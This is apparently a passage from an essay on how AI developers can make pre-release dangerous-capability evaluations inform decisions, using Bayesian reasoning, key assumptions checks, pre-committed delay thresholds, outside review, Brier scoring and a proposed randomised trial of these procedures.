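If poor tools mean that a capable model would score this badly 40% of the time, the probability falls only to

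(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.153, or about 15%.

The quality of the test makes a sevenfold difference. The company can check it by giving the same tasks to an older model known to be capable. If that model fails too, the test provides little evidence about the new one.

Next comes a key assumptions check:

| Assumption | Support | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Unsupported. They spent two days on it and used only the company's own tools. | The score understates what customers could do. |
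| The company tested the version it will release | Correct with caveats. Engineers trained the model further after the test. | The company has to repeat the test. |
| Filters will block most attempts at misuse | Correct with caveats. Ten employees tried to get round them for a week. | Safety depends on the model lacking the ability. |
| The company can withdraw the model if something goes wrong | Solid, because the model runs only on the company's computers. | A mistake would be permanent. |

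The company now writes down, before it has the results, which ones would delay the release. It will wait if the specialists complete more than 10 tasks, or if the older model also fails most of the tasks. An executive who wants to override this rule has to sign a written explanation.

Two weeks later, the specialists have completed 14 tasks, so the developer delays the release while engineers strengthen the filters. Without the rule, somebody might have argued for release by pointing out that the model still failed 36 tasks.

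An outside reviewer then examines the full test records and writes down a probability before seeing the company's. Ideally, someone other than the product's managers chooses the reviewer. The reviewer would also own no shares in the company and be free to publish criticism without its permission, leaving out only confidential details. The original five people also answer the first question again, so the company can see whether the exercise changed their estimates.

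Finally, someone scores the forecasts. If the specialists succeed, an average forecast of 10% from the employees gets a Brier score of 0.81, and an average of 40% from the outsiders gets 0.36, where lower is better. One question is too few to show a bias, but after 40 or 50 the company would know whether its employees are regularly too optimistic. It can score the 90-day question only if it releases the model, so it also needs questions about tests.

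All the numbers here are invented, and the group could get its own wrong, but an experiment can check the 40%.

### Signs of ritual use

Outsiders can often tell from dates and records whether such an exercise could have affected a decision. The clearest warning sign is that the company held it after announcing the release date. Other signs are that the assumptions were copied unchanged from the previous report, and that the company can't name any result that would have delayed the release.

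Some of the signs come from Haddon-Cave's list of faults in military safety cases. Consultants with little practical knowledge wrote the cases, minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and nobody opened the finished documents again. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. Anthropic's yearly compliance review has the same limit by design, because the policy restricts it to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review with a bad risk assessment, so it also needs the separate reviews of its reasoning.

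A rating that never changes is suspicious only after many exercises. If a useful exercise would change the rating one time in ten, 20 in a row would change nothing 12% of the time, and 40 in a row would change nothing 1.5% of the time.

Changes to a threshold are harder to interpret. Anthropic openly changed its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August reports. Companies have good reasons to improve a badly worded threshold, but they also have a motive to raise one that a model is about to cross. Readers can judge a change better if they know whether the company proposed it before or after seeing the model's results.

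A company can test its reviewers by planting an error in a draft, such as a test result that contradicts the conclusion, and seeing whether they find it. QinetiQ's staff would have failed this test because they hadn't read the reports. The company has to remove the error before anyone makes a decision. A reviewer who finds a planted error may still miss a mistaken belief that everyone shares.

### A trial that a developer could run

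No AI developer appears to have published a randomised trial of these procedures. Releases are too few to randomise, but a company could run a trial using past decisions whose outcomes it now knows. Participants would judge files, each containing what employees knew at the time about one safeguard or one dangerous ability. The files would include both cases where the reassuring conclusion turned out to be right and cases where testers later found a serious problem. Participants would need to be people who had not worked on the case or heard how it ended.

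The company would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first discusses each file as usual, the second lists rival explanations and carries out a key assumptions check, and the third spends the same number of hours requesting extra test results from an archive. The third group is included because, as Habli and colleagues point out, money spent on safety cases usually comes out of other safety work. Everyone then writes down the probability that the file hides a serious problem.

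Habli and colleagues also recommend testing rival theories of how a procedure works. A key assumptions check may help people find flaws, or it may only make them more cautious. The table shows what each theory might predict, with Brier scores for a trial in which half the files hide a problem and for normal work in which only 5% do:

| | Estimate for flawed files | Estimate for sound files | Brier score in the trial | Brier score in normal work |
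|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual discussion | 20% | 20% | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The check finds flaws | 50% | 22% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| The check only adds caution | 35% | 35% | 0.27 | 0.14 |

A check that only adds caution would look like a success in the trial but double the error in normal work. The researchers should therefore focus on whether the check widens the gap between the estimates for flawed and sound files.

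As in a trial of ACH, developers would need about 100 people in each group to detect an effect of d = 0.4, and more if people work in teams. Few companies can spare 300 suitable employees. The six that signed the White House agreement could supply 50 each if, before the trial begins, they agree on the files and the scoring and promise to publish the results.
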